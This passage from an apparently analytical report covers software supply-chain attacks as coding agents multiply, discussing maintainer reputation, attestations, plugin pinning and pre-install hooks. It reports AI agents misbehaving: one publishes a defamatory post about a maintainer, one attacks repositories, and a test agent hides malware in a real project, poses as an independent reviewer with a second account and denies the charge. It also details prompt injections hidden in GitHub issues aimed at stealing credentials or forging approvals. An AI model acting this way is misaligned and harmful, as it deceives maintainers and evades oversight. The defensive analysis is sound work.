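If most agents use the same few hundred packages, registries and security companies can concentrate on those. They can require stronger login protection for the packages' maintainers and examine each new version more closely. A malicious version of a popular package also has more users who might notice it. This work is harder when agents choose a wider variety of packages. Vangala and Malik point out that if an agent picks different packages every time, a security review of one run's dependencies doesn't carry over to the next.

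Defenders can also correct many agents with one rule. YUL returned a message with the right version, and the agent switched to the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs with Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek.

In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, however, DeepSeek suspected that YUL's message was an attack because the message recommended versions newer than the model's training data. Opus voiced no such suspicion. Sharma and colleagues think the agents differed because Claude Code tells the model to treat these messages as coming from the user, while the other harness, OpenCode, presented the message as an ordinary error. Most of those 9 DeepSeek runs still ended on the recommended version.

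A shared rule can also fail for every agent that uses it at once. YUL always requires the latest release, so while a malicious version is listed as the latest, the rule would stop an agent from using an older, clean version and make it install the malicious one. The more effective the rule is at getting agents to use the latest release, the more of them would install the malicious version.

Uniformity therefore seems most useful to defenders against known problems, such as old vulnerabilities and weak protection on popular accounts. When a package is newly poisoned, the attacker acts first. A rule blocking the malicious version can reach every agent within minutes of being written, but the worm of August 2026 reportedly infected more than 1,300 packages within about a day.

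## The reputation of maintainers and contributors

The attacker who poisoned keyv broke into a maintainer's account. A more patient attacker can get the same access without breaking in, by gaming the reputation of a person instead of a package. This attacker contributes useful work to a project until its maintainers hand over some control.

### What a contributor's record shows

A GitHub profile shows how old an account is and how often its owner contributes. Maintainers can also look up which changes other projects accepted from the account and how its owner behaved in disagreements. *ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) notes that projects may judge newcomers by their standing and connections but rarely by security, and that reviewers often favour people they know.

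Relying on a contributor's record saves time, because checking that a change works is much quicker than ruling out a hidden backdoor. It also made some sense, because each accepted change took work and needed a maintainer's approval. Suppose a change takes three hours and an attacker's time is worth $30 an hour. Fifty accepted changes then cost $4,500, while 50 stars cost $5. Honest contributors spend the same hours but usually get something else in return, such as a fix for a bug that was bothering them. Their net cost is therefore lower than a faker's, as Spence's theory requires.

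### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is an open source tool for compressing files. In March 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor that one of the project's maintainers had put in it. The backdoor could give attackers full control of affected computers.

According to Kalu and colleagues, the attacker opened a GitHub account in January 2021 and joined the project that October. The attacker then contributed harmless changes and eventually became a co-maintainer. The backdoor was discovered 29 months after the attacker joined. If the work took one day a week at $300 a day, it cost about $38,000, over 30 times Churilov's estimate of the cost of searching for invented package names. The attacker risked losing that whole investment if anyone noticed the backdoor early.

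Kalu and colleagues argue that the account had looked suspicious because its earlier contributions were in private projects and its first public pull request added features to a small set of projects instead of fixing problems. But the account showed these signs in 2021, when many honest newcomers would have looked the same, and every change accepted after that made its record more convincing. Kalu and colleagues acknowledge that no reputation system works against someone who builds trust deliberately, but point out that doing so takes substantial resources.

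### Buying a history

Parts of a contributor's record were for sale long before coding agents existed. For *Understanding Promotion-as-a-Service on GitHub* (2020), Du, Yang and colleagues bought 1,023 stars and forks (copies of a project) from ten sellers. They used the accounts that delivered these to train a program to recognise similar accounts, mainly by the share of an account's activity that was stars and forks and by how quickly these followed one another. The program flagged 63,872 accounts active between 2015 and 2019. Its examples of honest users were all contributors to popular projects, so it may have wrongly flagged some people who mostly just star projects.

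The sellers preferred old accounts. Most of the accounts flagged in 2018 were created between February 2013 and July 2016, and Du and colleagues suspect that sellers had bought, rented or broken into them. One merchant charged about $2.07 per account. Some 78% of the flagged accounts had a personal profile picture, compared with 26% of a random sample, so having a picture was, if anything, a reason for suspicion. GitHub had banned only about 4% of the flagged accounts.

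Sellers could also invent past work. GitHub lets people add commits retroactively, for example after a period without internet access. Sellers used this feature to raise the number of contributions shown for 2016 on Du and colleagues' test project from 2 to 190. Job seekers probably bought such services more often than attackers did. Some Chinese job advertisements required applicants to own a project with at least 100 stars.

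But these sellers faked only what an account's owner controls, such as the account's age, its picture and the commits in the owner's own projects. They couldn't fake another project's decision to accept a change.

### When acceptable changes become cheap

Agents make those accepted changes cheaper to obtain. Willison (2026) quotes Jannis Leidel's estimate that one in ten AI-generated pull requests meets a project's standards. If each attempt costs $1, an attacker could get 50 changes accepted for about $500 instead of $4,500. At 15 minutes each, the 500 attempts would also take 125 hours of maintainers' time, which the attacker doesn't pay for.

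The number of pull requests is already growing quickly. Willison cites GitHub's figure of 220 million accepted pull requests a month in 2026, about triple the number less than a year earlier. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report that the software company Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, including those from its own staff. Spending just five minutes reviewing each one would take about 830 hours a week, which is the work of about 21 full-time reviewers.

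Agents can help with reviewing, but they aren't free either. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how the AutoGPT project tests pull requests with eight agents, each with a different job. This costs so much that the project now does it only for very small or very large changes.

An agent can't make an account age faster, but an attacker can age 100 accounts at once. Building their contribution records at $500 each would cost $50,000. If one account gained the right to publish a popular package, the attacker would have spent as much as on the stolen account in the earlier example, where poisoning the dominant package brought in $180,000. That success rate may be too optimistic, since maintainers don't hand over a package to everyone who has fixed 50 small bugs. But the attacker can keep trying with the accounts that haven't succeeded.

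Some projects have responded by trusting people less. Jazzband, a group that maintained Python packages, let every member change its code directly. In March 2026 Leidel announced that the group was winding down because AI-generated spam had made this policy unsafe.

### Accounts run by agents

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database package PouchDB, got an email from an agent calling itself Kai Gritun. It said that it was an autonomous AI agent, that OpenClaw had accepted at least six of its pull requests, and that it wanted to contribute to important projects. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that Socket, where Lawson works, called this "reputation farming" and warned that it could prepare the way for attacks on such projects.

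Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that an AI agent's account opened over 100 pull requests in two weeks. Established projects such as Nx accepted some of them, though the agent had not disclosed that it was an AI. The agent cited the accepted changes in emails advertising for paid work, so the motive may have been ordinary self-promotion. A maintainer looking at the account's record could not distinguish that from an attacker building a reputation.

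Agents can also damage a maintainer's reputation. In February, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting package Matplotlib, closed an agent's pull request. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes. In comments quoted by jmason.ie (2026), Shambaugh said that a person who found the post would probably be confused but would ask him about it or look up what had happened. He was less sure what another agent would do. An agent that checks maintainers' reputations by searching the web could treat such a post as true, just as Gemini 3 Flash treated fabricated recommendations as real.

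The agent's anonymous operator later called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*. The operator had switched between models from several companies. The account's record therefore reflected several models, and its past behaviour might not have predicted what it would do next.

Other attacks didn't depend on the account's reputation. Between 21 February and 2 March, an account called hackerbot-claw opened at least 12 pull requests and attacked at least seven projects, including some belonging to Microsoft and Datadog (StepSecurity, 2026). The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *An AI agent compromised 7 open-source repos in one week* (Ishchin, 2026) dates its creation to 20 February. The targets' build systems automatically ran code from outsiders' pull requests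 with access to the projects' credentials, so the attack could succeed before any maintainer looked at the account. Datadog responded within nine hours, partly by making its build system check the pull request author's relationship to the project.

### A fake reviewer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including how well they attack computer systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attacked a real open source project. The agent had wrongly concluded that this would help it break into the simulated network it was supposed to attack.

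An AI agent created a GitHub account and submitted a genuine bug fix with malware hidden inside. Sinan Can Demir, a student, noticed the malware and warned the maintainer. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Demir had been looking for projects to help with, partly to improve his GitHub profile, which some employers use to judge applicants.

The agent denied the accusation and used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the code and found it safe. According to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*, it timed the comments to make the two accounts seem unconnected. It also edited its earlier posts and sent messages under false names urging the maintainer to accept the change.

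This nearly worked on Demir. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he began to doubt himself when both accounts contradicted him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off filters that normally block cyberattacks, and an error in the instructions ruled out the intended way into the simulated network. Agents took unauthorised actions in only 10 of 122 runs, and AISI can't say when this agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Still, the agent tried to manufacture a consensus within a run of only 34.5 hours, whereas the XZ attacker spent years earning one maintainer's trust. The attempt failed because somebody tested the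 code instead of relying on the apparent consensus.

### Hidden text for the maintainers' own agents

Many projects now use agents to review pull requests and to sort issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone can post. An attacker may then need to persuade an agent instead of a maintainer. GitHub's formatting allows comments that don't appear on the page, but an agent usually reads the raw text, which includes them.

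*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched for hidden text addressed to agents. The researchers collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million, and added 48 million items from an archive that also covers comments. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141, of which 7,890 contained only text that GitHub had copied from the projects' own templates. The researchers reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281.

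| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | A note claiming a task so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request to review the change in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing contributors' agents | 345 | A warning not to edit the section meant for people |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | An instruction to reveal the project's credentials |

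The 43 attacks work out to about one per 3.3 million items. Nakibly and Babo also found four attacks in the READMEs of the two million most-starred projects. Their count excludes attacks written in plain view, so the true number is higher.

Most attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 were aimed at an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorted issues, and 19 were aimed at projects owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine attacks, the attacker named the agent's actual tools or output fields, and so had read the project's configuration. The most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal credentials. In eight cases, the attacker tried to forge the agent's decision, for example by telling it that someone had already approved the issue.

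Eleven of the 43 came from a single account, which posted the same bait in its own projects. Before working on the issue, an agent had to star all of the account's projects, follow the account and copy the project. The stars would have come from real users' accounts, so they would be harder to detect than stars bought from a seller. Nakibly and Babo don't report how many agents complied.

Checking the age of the attackers' accounts would have been almost useless. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old, and only two were less than a month old. Some of these people may have been security researchers. The author's relationship to the project was far more informative. Project owners posted 13 of the attacks on their own projects. All but one of the rest came from accounts with no connection to the project, and the exception came from an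 account that no longer exists.

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by replaying all 43 on five current models with simulated tools. Four models never carried out the hidden instructions. The smallest, GPT-5.6-luna, followed them in eight cases (19%). A small, cheap model is a natural choice for an agent that reads every new issue, so its result may be the most relevant. However, each model gave only one response per attack, and real projects use different instructions and restrictions.

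After Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden text, none of the models followed its instructions. But removing all hidden text would break projects that use it to coordinate their own agents. Malicious text is hard to distinguish from legitimate text, because only 32 of the 1,019 items that the models labelled as attacks were real attacks. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend deleting hidden text from outsiders and keeping hidden text from project members and their bots.

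Attackers could also copy the coordination notes. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden notes in ten projects recording that a change had approval, was ready to merge or had bypassed a check. Anyone who can comment can type the same words, though Nakibly and Babo found no attacker copying a real note. They didn't test whether the projects' software checks who wrote a note.

### Scoring contributors

Kalu and colleagues propose giving maintainers a security score for each contributor, through what they call an Actor Reputation Metric System, or ARMS. It would use seven signals. Two concern the contributor's own work, such as how serious its vulnerabilities are and how quickly the contributor fixes them. The other five concern the security settings of the contributor's projects, such as whether they scan code automatically or restrict direct changes. One version of the score is

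R = C × Σ αₛ × Scoreₛ

Here Scoreₛ is the contributor's result on signal s, between 0 and 1, and αₛ is the weight of that signal. C adjusts the total for how long the contributor has been active and how well connected they are. Work on widely used projects counts for more. Reviewers would use the score to decide how closely to check a change, not whether to accept it.

Kalu and colleagues have proposed ARMS but haven't yet tested whether its score predicts anything. Some of it looks easy to game. For example, an attacker can open a few projects and turn on every recommended security setting. ARMS also measures how widely a project is used by its downloads, stars or forks, all of which an attacker can easily inflate. Kalu and colleagues suggest having people supervise the scores and giving old activity less weight, but agents can keep an account active for years.

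Scoring newcomers is another problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 new contributors are malicious, and a score flags nine of them and 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 1,008 people, 999 of them honest. Kalu and colleagues want maintainers to treat a missing history as unknown rather than bad, and to ask for smaller changes or extra review instead of rejecting people. That is fairer, but it uses up the review time the score was supposed to save. They also expect some people to contribute less if they know about the scoring, so they would limit ARMS to critical projects such as the Linux kernel.

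Kalu and colleagues suggest tying an agent's score to a particular version, because an agent can change quickly. This would work only if maintainers knew which version was running. That would be hard to know for an agent like the Matplotlib one, whose operator kept switching models.

### Vouching

A simpler alternative is to accept contributions only from people a known maintainer has vouched for. An attacker can't buy a real maintainer's endorsement as easily as a star, and an agent can't produce one by opening another account. This rule would have made the second account in the AISI case useless, since nobody knew its supposed owner.

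The scheme depends on limiting who can vouch. If every new member can vouch for three others, one malicious member can admit 39 accounts in three rounds. The project would need to record who vouched for whom so that it could remove the whole group, and perhaps penalise whoever vouched for the first member. But the harsher the penalty, the less willing maintainers will be to vouch for a stranger, so talented people who don't know anyone would find it hard to join.

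A strict version could also shut out people who help. Demir was an outsider to the project he protected, and a rule that blocked comments from strangers might have prevented his warning. Vouching would not have stopped the XZ attacker either, because a project willing to make someone a co-maintainer would surely have vouched for them.

Neither vouching nor scoring helps once somebody steals a trusted account. In July 2018, attackers obtained the npm credentials of a maintainer of ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code, and published malicious versions. The maintainer hadn't turned on two-factor authentication. Kalu and colleagues exclude such cases from ARMS because the account's history is genuine. They suggest that projects process changes from high-scoring contributors faster while keeping their normal rules. If busy maintainers then check those changes less carefully, a high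 score will make an account more valuable to steal.

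## Signatures and build records that agents seldom read

A package keeps its reputation even after an attacker steals a maintainer's account. Signatures and build records, by contrast, apply to the exact file an agent is about to install, and a program can check them without evaluating the package or its maintainers.

### What each record proves

These records depend on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern algorithm. A maintainer creates a digital signature for a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

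A signed release is a package file with a cryptographic signature. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a package. A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. Trusted publishing lets a registry recognise a build system that the maintainer has authorised to publish new versions.

| Record | What it proves | Who can check it | What it leaves open |
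|---|---|---|---|
| Signed release | The holder of a certain key signed this exact file | Anyone with the right public key | Whether somebody stole the key, and whether the code is safe |
| Provenance attestation | A certain build system made this file from a certain version of the source code | Anyone who knows which source to expect | Whether that source code is safe |
| Software bill of materials | Nothing by itself, because the producer writes the list | Anyone who compares it with the software | Whether the components are safe |
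| Trusted publishing | The upload came from an authorised build | The registry, at the time of the upload | Whether an attacker controlled the build |

A bill of materials is most useful after an attack. When malware got into keyv, a company with a list for each of its products could search the lists for the bad versions instead of inspecting every machine. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires these lists in a machine-readable format, as Shan (2026) notes in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*

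Trusted publishing replaces the long-lived token that a build system used to need to publish packages. The token works like a password, and attackers often steal it. With trusted publishing, which npm has offered since July 2025, the maintainer tells npm which GitHub project and which workflow (a file of build instructions) may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity, and npm gives it a credential that soon expires. GitHub (2025) said that each package published this way gets a provenance attestation automatically unless the maintainer opts out.

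This raises F in the profit formula for anyone who wants to poison a package. Malware on a developer's machine can no longer find a publishing token there, so the attacker has to get into the GitHub project or its build system.

### From a package back to its source code

Suppose an agent wants to install version 2.4.0 of a package that parses dates. A program could trace the file back to its source code in five steps:

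1. Download the package and its attestation, and calculate the package's hash.
2. Compare that hash with the one in the attestation. If they differ, the attestation belongs to another file.
3. Check the attestation's signature, and the certificate that ties the signing key to a particular build. This fails if anyone has edited the attestation.
4. Read the GitHub project, workflow, branch and commit in the attestation, and compare them with the ones the maintainers use for releases. A branch is a separate line of work within a project.
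5. Fetch that commit and inspect the code.

A program can do the first four steps in seconds. The fifth takes judgement, and it is the only one that deals with safety.

The expected values in the fourth step have to come from somewhere other than the attestation. Otherwise an attacker can publish a package from their own GitHub project, and the program will correctly confirm that it came from there.

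The attackers who hijacked Red Hat's npm packages in June 2026 would have passed the first three steps. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) reports that they used a compromised maintainer account to add a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches. npm accepted the uploads, and the malicious packages had valid attestations. The article explains that npm's trusted publishing relied on the workflow's filename and accepted it on any branch. The attestations accurately recorded the short-lived branches, but nobody checked that information.

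In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company CloudSEK had linked another campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance. Attackers also target maintainers directly. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland describes a campaign against maintainers of major JavaScript packages, in which the attackers urged one maintainer to install "review software" from a direct download link. Someone who controls a maintainer's computer may be able to publish through the project's own build, in which case every build record would be genuine.

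How much an attestation helps therefore depends on how the attacker publishes the malicious version:

| How the attacker publishes | Does checking the attestation catch it? |
|---|---|
| Under a misspelled or invented name, from the attacker's own project | No, because the attestation is genuine |
| With a stolen npm token, from the attacker's computer | Yes, if the package's releases normally have an attestation |
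| From an unusual branch of the genuine project | Only if the program also checks the branch |
| From the usual branch, after a maintainer accepts a malicious change | No |

Attestations would also make it harder for attackers to claim another project's stars for a malicious package. A rating service could require an attestation that a package came from a project before crediting the package with that project's stars.

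npm now has a further safeguard for projects that choose to use it. A build can upload a new version to a waiting area, and a maintainer then has to approve the release with two-factor authentication. Since September 2026, maintainers can give this approval only after npm has finished scanning the version for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). This could have stopped the Red Hat releases if the projects had required approval and the attackers couldn't supply the second factor.

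Projects that still use tokens can now create one that uploads packages only to the waiting area. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that such a token can still change a package's version labels. A thief could presumably use it to point the "latest" label at an old version with a known flaw. Starting in January 2027, npm plans to block direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication.

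### Whether agents look at the records

These records protect an agent's user only if something checks them. Shan, a researcher at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the US, tested whether agents check them. Shan fixed the design and analysis before running the trials between 30 August and 3 September 2026.

The trials used six research software projects, three for supercomputing and three for quantum computing, which Shan drew from a list of 87 in a random order. Shan made nine copies of each project. One was unmodified. Four each added a single valid record, which was a bill of materials, a signature, an attestation, or a security file listing the project's official channels. Two more had a signature or attestation from the wrong identity, as a forgery would. Of the last two, one had all four valid records and the other had metadata that contradicted itself in ways Shan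 had found in real projects.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, an open model that ran on Shan's own hardware. Each model ran in two simple harnesses, one that required approval before every command and one that didn't, which gave 108 combinations of project, copy and harness per model. Shan ran each combination three times on the two commercial models and ten times on Qwen, and doubled these numbers for the unmodified copies. This came to 360 trials for each commercial model and 1,200 for Qwen, or 1,920 in total.

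In each trial, the agent received a copy of the project and a request to install it. Shan used the computer's logs, not the agent's own account, to see whether the agent had opened any of the records, not counting the README, before installing the project.

Agents opened a record first in 9 of the 1,920 trials, or about 0.5%. No agent ran a command to verify a signature or attestation. In six of the nine trials, the agent then installed the software. In the other three, it ran out of turns or produced unreadable output before installing anything.

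Adding the records made no measurable difference. Agents opened a record in 8 of the 1,344 trials with an added record and in none of the 384 with the unmodified copy (p = 0.50). The only other opening was in a trial whose copy had contradictory metadata. Copies with valid attestations had the most openings, 4 in 192 trials, but copies with all four records had none. A signature or attestation from the wrong identity also made no difference, because no agent ran the check that would have exposed it.

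All nine trials in which an agent opened a record used Sonnet 5, and they involved only two of the six projects. At least seven involved faasm, which has no Python package metadata, so the agent may have had to explore more of its files. The approval step didn't help, since agents opened a record in three trials with it and six without it.

Shan then ran a smaller test of three models that were at the frontier at the time, using only the unmodified copies and those with all four records. The table combines both sets of trials.

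| Model | Cost per trial | Trials | Opened a record before installing or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | No fee | 1,200 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.014 | 360 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.10 | 360 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.048 | 72 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | $0.068 | 72 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $1.00 | 50 | 0 |

Fable 5, which cost about ten times as much per trial as Sonnet 5, had only 50 trials because the study reached its $100 budget. It never opened a record, but neither did Sonnet 5 in its 108 trials on the same two kinds of copy, so this doesn't show that Fable 5 was less careful. With so few trials, Fable 5's true rate of opening records could be as high as about 7%.

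Shan spent an average of $4.11 on Sonnet 5 for each of its nine openings, but this isn't the cost of verification because Sonnet 5 never verified anything. Shan concludes that buyers should pay for a harness that checks every installation rather than for a more expensive model.

### How far the results apply

The trials differed from an ordinary installation in ways that may have discouraged checking. The agents installed each project from a local copy instead of downloading a package from a registry. They had no network access, so they couldn't have looked up a signature in a public log. Checking the signature would also have proved little about the code they ran, because it covered an archive of the source code rather than the local copy they installed.

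Most of the installations failed because the agents couldn't download dependencies. Of 1,779 install commands across all six models, 1,214 ended in an error. Shan counted the decision to run the command, but an agent might behave differently after a successful installation.

A script approved every request, so the trials don't show what happens when a person refuses a command or asks where the software came from. Every trial in a given harness used the same prompt, and Shan didn't test one that told agents to check signatures. Shan also didn't test people, who may not check these records any more often than agents do.

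Research software projects rarely publish signatures or build records. In an earlier study of 30 supercomputing and quantum computing projects, Shan found two with signed releases, one with an attestation and none with a bill of materials. An agent that required an attestation would have rejected 29 of the 30.

These limits make the exact rate uncertain, but the results still count against the idea that publishing a record is enough. Six models ignored nearly every record available to them, and an attacker has no reason to forge records that agents don't read.

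### An authorised name that anyone could claim

A program that always checks can still fail if it compares the wrong thing, as npm's check for trusted publishing did. GitHub gives every project a permanent number, but npm identified a project only by its name and its owner's name until the project had published its first version of a package, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

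If a maintainer authorised a project to publish an npm package and then renamed, moved or deleted that project, somebody else could sometimes claim the old name. npm would treat the newcomer's project as the authorised one and let it publish the maintainer's package. Bloom Security, which found the flaw, demonstrated this on its own package. The resulting release had a valid attestation that listed the newcomer's project, as Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*.

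Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, or about 22 a day each. If a malicious version of one package stayed online for a day and every download reached a different machine worth $10, the attacker would earn about $220. But claiming a free name costs almost nothing, so the attacker could take over many at once. Even if only one download in ten reached such a machine, all 1,500 packages would bring in about $33,000 in a day.

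Hijacking a small package could also help an attacker compromise a much larger one. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, describes a case in which an agent installs the hijacked package on the computer of someone who maintains a popular package, which the attacker can then poison.

Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies. The figures come from dozens of organisations, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026), which also reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. If agents everywhere opened records as rarely as they did in Shan's trials, they would do so for fewer than two of those 350 installations.

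Bloom told GitHub about the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new authorisation now expires unless the project publishes a version within 48 hours. Publishing ties the authorisation to the project's permanent number. npm also stopped accepting uploads from builds that start when somebody comments on an issue, which outsiders can often do. Zorz notes that GitHub didn't say whether the fix covers projects that had already published. Myers told Zorz that nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

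### Plugin versions that agents recorded but didn't check

Coding agents had a similar problem with their own plugins, which are bundles that can add skills, commands or MCP servers to an agent. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that, without further protection, anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever code is in its project at that moment. Marketplaces therefore pin a plugin by reviewing one version and recording its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies that version. The agent is then supposed to install only that version.

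AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's project could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

An attacker can avoid having to find new victims by publishing a useful, harmless plugin, waiting for it to pass review and gain users, and then replacing its code with malicious code. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so users don't have to do anything to receive the new version.

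The missing check takes one line of code, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell*. After fetching the plugin, the agent has to compare what it received with the pin and stop if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by 21 September. Microsoft hadn't yet fixed Copilot, and Google said it wouldn't fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent determines which code a pin refers to. Even if a marketplace records the right hash, the record is useless unless the program on the user's machine compares it with the code. AIR sells a competing marketplace and a filter for add-ons, but this argument doesn't depend on its products.

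### What makes a record suitable for agents

A record is useful to an agent if it is hard to fake, applies to one exact file, and can be checked by a program. Most of the evidence people use fails at least one of these tests.

In signalling theory, a record is credible only if it is harder for a faker to produce than for an honest producer. Trusted publishing gives honest maintainers an attestation with no extra work, but it does the same for attackers. It is harder for an attacker to get an attestation that lists the genuine project and its usual release branch. An attestation is therefore a strong signal only if the program checking it compares those details with values it got elsewhere. The same is true of signatures, because if the only copy of the public key comes with the package, an attacker can replace both.

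A record also has to apply to one exact file, because a poisoned version inherits the package's reputation but has a different hash.

A program has to be able to check signatures and build records and reach a definite answer without relying on a model's reading of the text, because an attacker can sway that reading with false claims in the README. The program also has to run on every installation, and a model that opens a record in only one trial out of 200 won't make that happen by itself.

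Few packages can meet all these conditions while so many projects publish no attestations. But a missing attestation can still be a warning sign. If the last 40 versions of a package came with an attestation from the same project and the newest has none, somebody may have published the newest version with a stolen token. A program can detect that change without any other information about the package, although it will also block some releases from honest maintainers who have just changed how they publish.

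## Checks enforced before installation

The simplest way to get an agent to check packages is to instruct it to do so. Bagmar and Saraf tested three Codex models on two of their altered projects, using increasingly specific security instructions. One project had an untrusted registry hidden in its dependency list, and the other required a package version with a known vulnerability. Each figure below comes from 15 runs.

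| Instruction to the agent | Caught the hidden registry | Caught the vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any registry other than PyPI | 93% | 0% |

None of these instructions mentioned versions. One agent called the version "quite old" but installed it anyway. When Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every version for known vulnerabilities, it refused the vulnerable one in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. The models had the knowledge but applied it only to the danger named in the prompt, so an attacker can use a different kind of attack.

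Asking an agent for a security review after installation works well but comes too late. In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all ten runs and identified it in all ten when asked for a review, but the package's code had already run. Installer warnings also come too late, since npm lists known vulnerabilities after installing a package, and an agent may not pass them on. Opus 4.8 reported npm's warnings to the user in 20 of 20 cases and GPT-5.5 in 1 of 20.

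### One package request, seven checks

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a hook of about 400 lines, a program that Claude Code runs before each shell command. The harness runs it regardless of how the model assesses the package, and if the hook rejects a command, the shell never receives it.

Suppose an agent has read an altered README and wants to install azurecore instead of azure-core. The hook makes seven checks:

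1. **Settings:** Does the command switch the installer to a different configuration file, which could add a registry unseen? It doesn't.
2. **Source:** Is every registry in the command on a short list of trusted addresses? The command uses only PyPI, so it passes.
3. **Hidden instructions:** If the command refers to a dependency list, does that file add registries or versions? This command names the package directly.
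4. **Name:** Is the name one small edit away from a popular package's name, or identical apart from hyphens and dots? It matches azure-core, so the hook records a warning.
5. **Existence:** Is the package on PyPI? Nobody had registered azurecore at the time of the tests, so the hook records another warning.
6. **Age:** If the package exists, did it first appear less than 30 days ago? This would catch an attacker who registered the name last week.
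7. **Vulnerabilities:** If the command specifies a version, does the public database OSV list a flaw in it that a later version fixes? The command specifies none.

The hook blocks the command and sends its warnings to the agent, which can then request azure-core and go through the checks again.

The hook caught the attack in 10 of the 11 scenarios Bagmar and Saraf tested. It missed the one with a misleading error message because the package the message suggested exists on PyPI, but every agent had rejected that package without the hook. The name and source checks also wrongly flagged 5 of PyPI's 1,000 most downloaded packages, including tomli, which is one letter away from toml.

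Bagmar and Saraf built the hook to catch these scenarios, so its result of ten out of 11 is not an estimate of how many real attacks it would stop. The hook also reads only pip's install commands, and agents can install Python packages in other ways.

Some attacks would pass all seven checks. A slopsquatter can register an invented name that resembles nothing popular and wait 30 days. *ConfuGuard* (2025) found that in 32 of 240 malicious npm packages with confusing names, attackers added the malware at least five days after the first release. A poisoned version of a well-known package would also pass, because the age check uses the date of the package's first release rather than the version's release date.

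### What the other controls change

In the profit formula N × q × (1 − D) × V − F, the hook raises D, the share of installs blocked before malicious code runs. Other controls change other terms, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Control | Main effect on the formula | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security prompt | Lowers q for the danger it names | Controlled runs |
| Hook before installation | Raises D | Runs on attacks it was built to catch |
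| Approved catalogue | Lowers q | No measurement |
| Lock file with exact versions | Lowers N for poisoned updates | No measurement of attackers' losses |
| Blocked install scripts | Raises D until attackers adapt | Records of past malware |
| Isolated environment | Lowers V | No measurement |
| Malware scanner | Raises D | Test collections |
| Waiting period | Lowers N | Replay of past attacks |
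| Protected download counts | Raises F for reputation gaming | No measurement |
| Reserved names | Lowers q to zero for those names | Counts of invented names |

### Catalogues, lock files and exact versions

A company can restrict its agents to a catalogue of approved packages. The agents then can't install a misspelled or invented package that isn't in the catalogue, and an attacker who writes a persuasive README has to convince a reviewer instead of a model. At an hour per package and $60 an hour, reviewing a catalogue of 2,000 packages would cost $120,000, not including reviews of updates.

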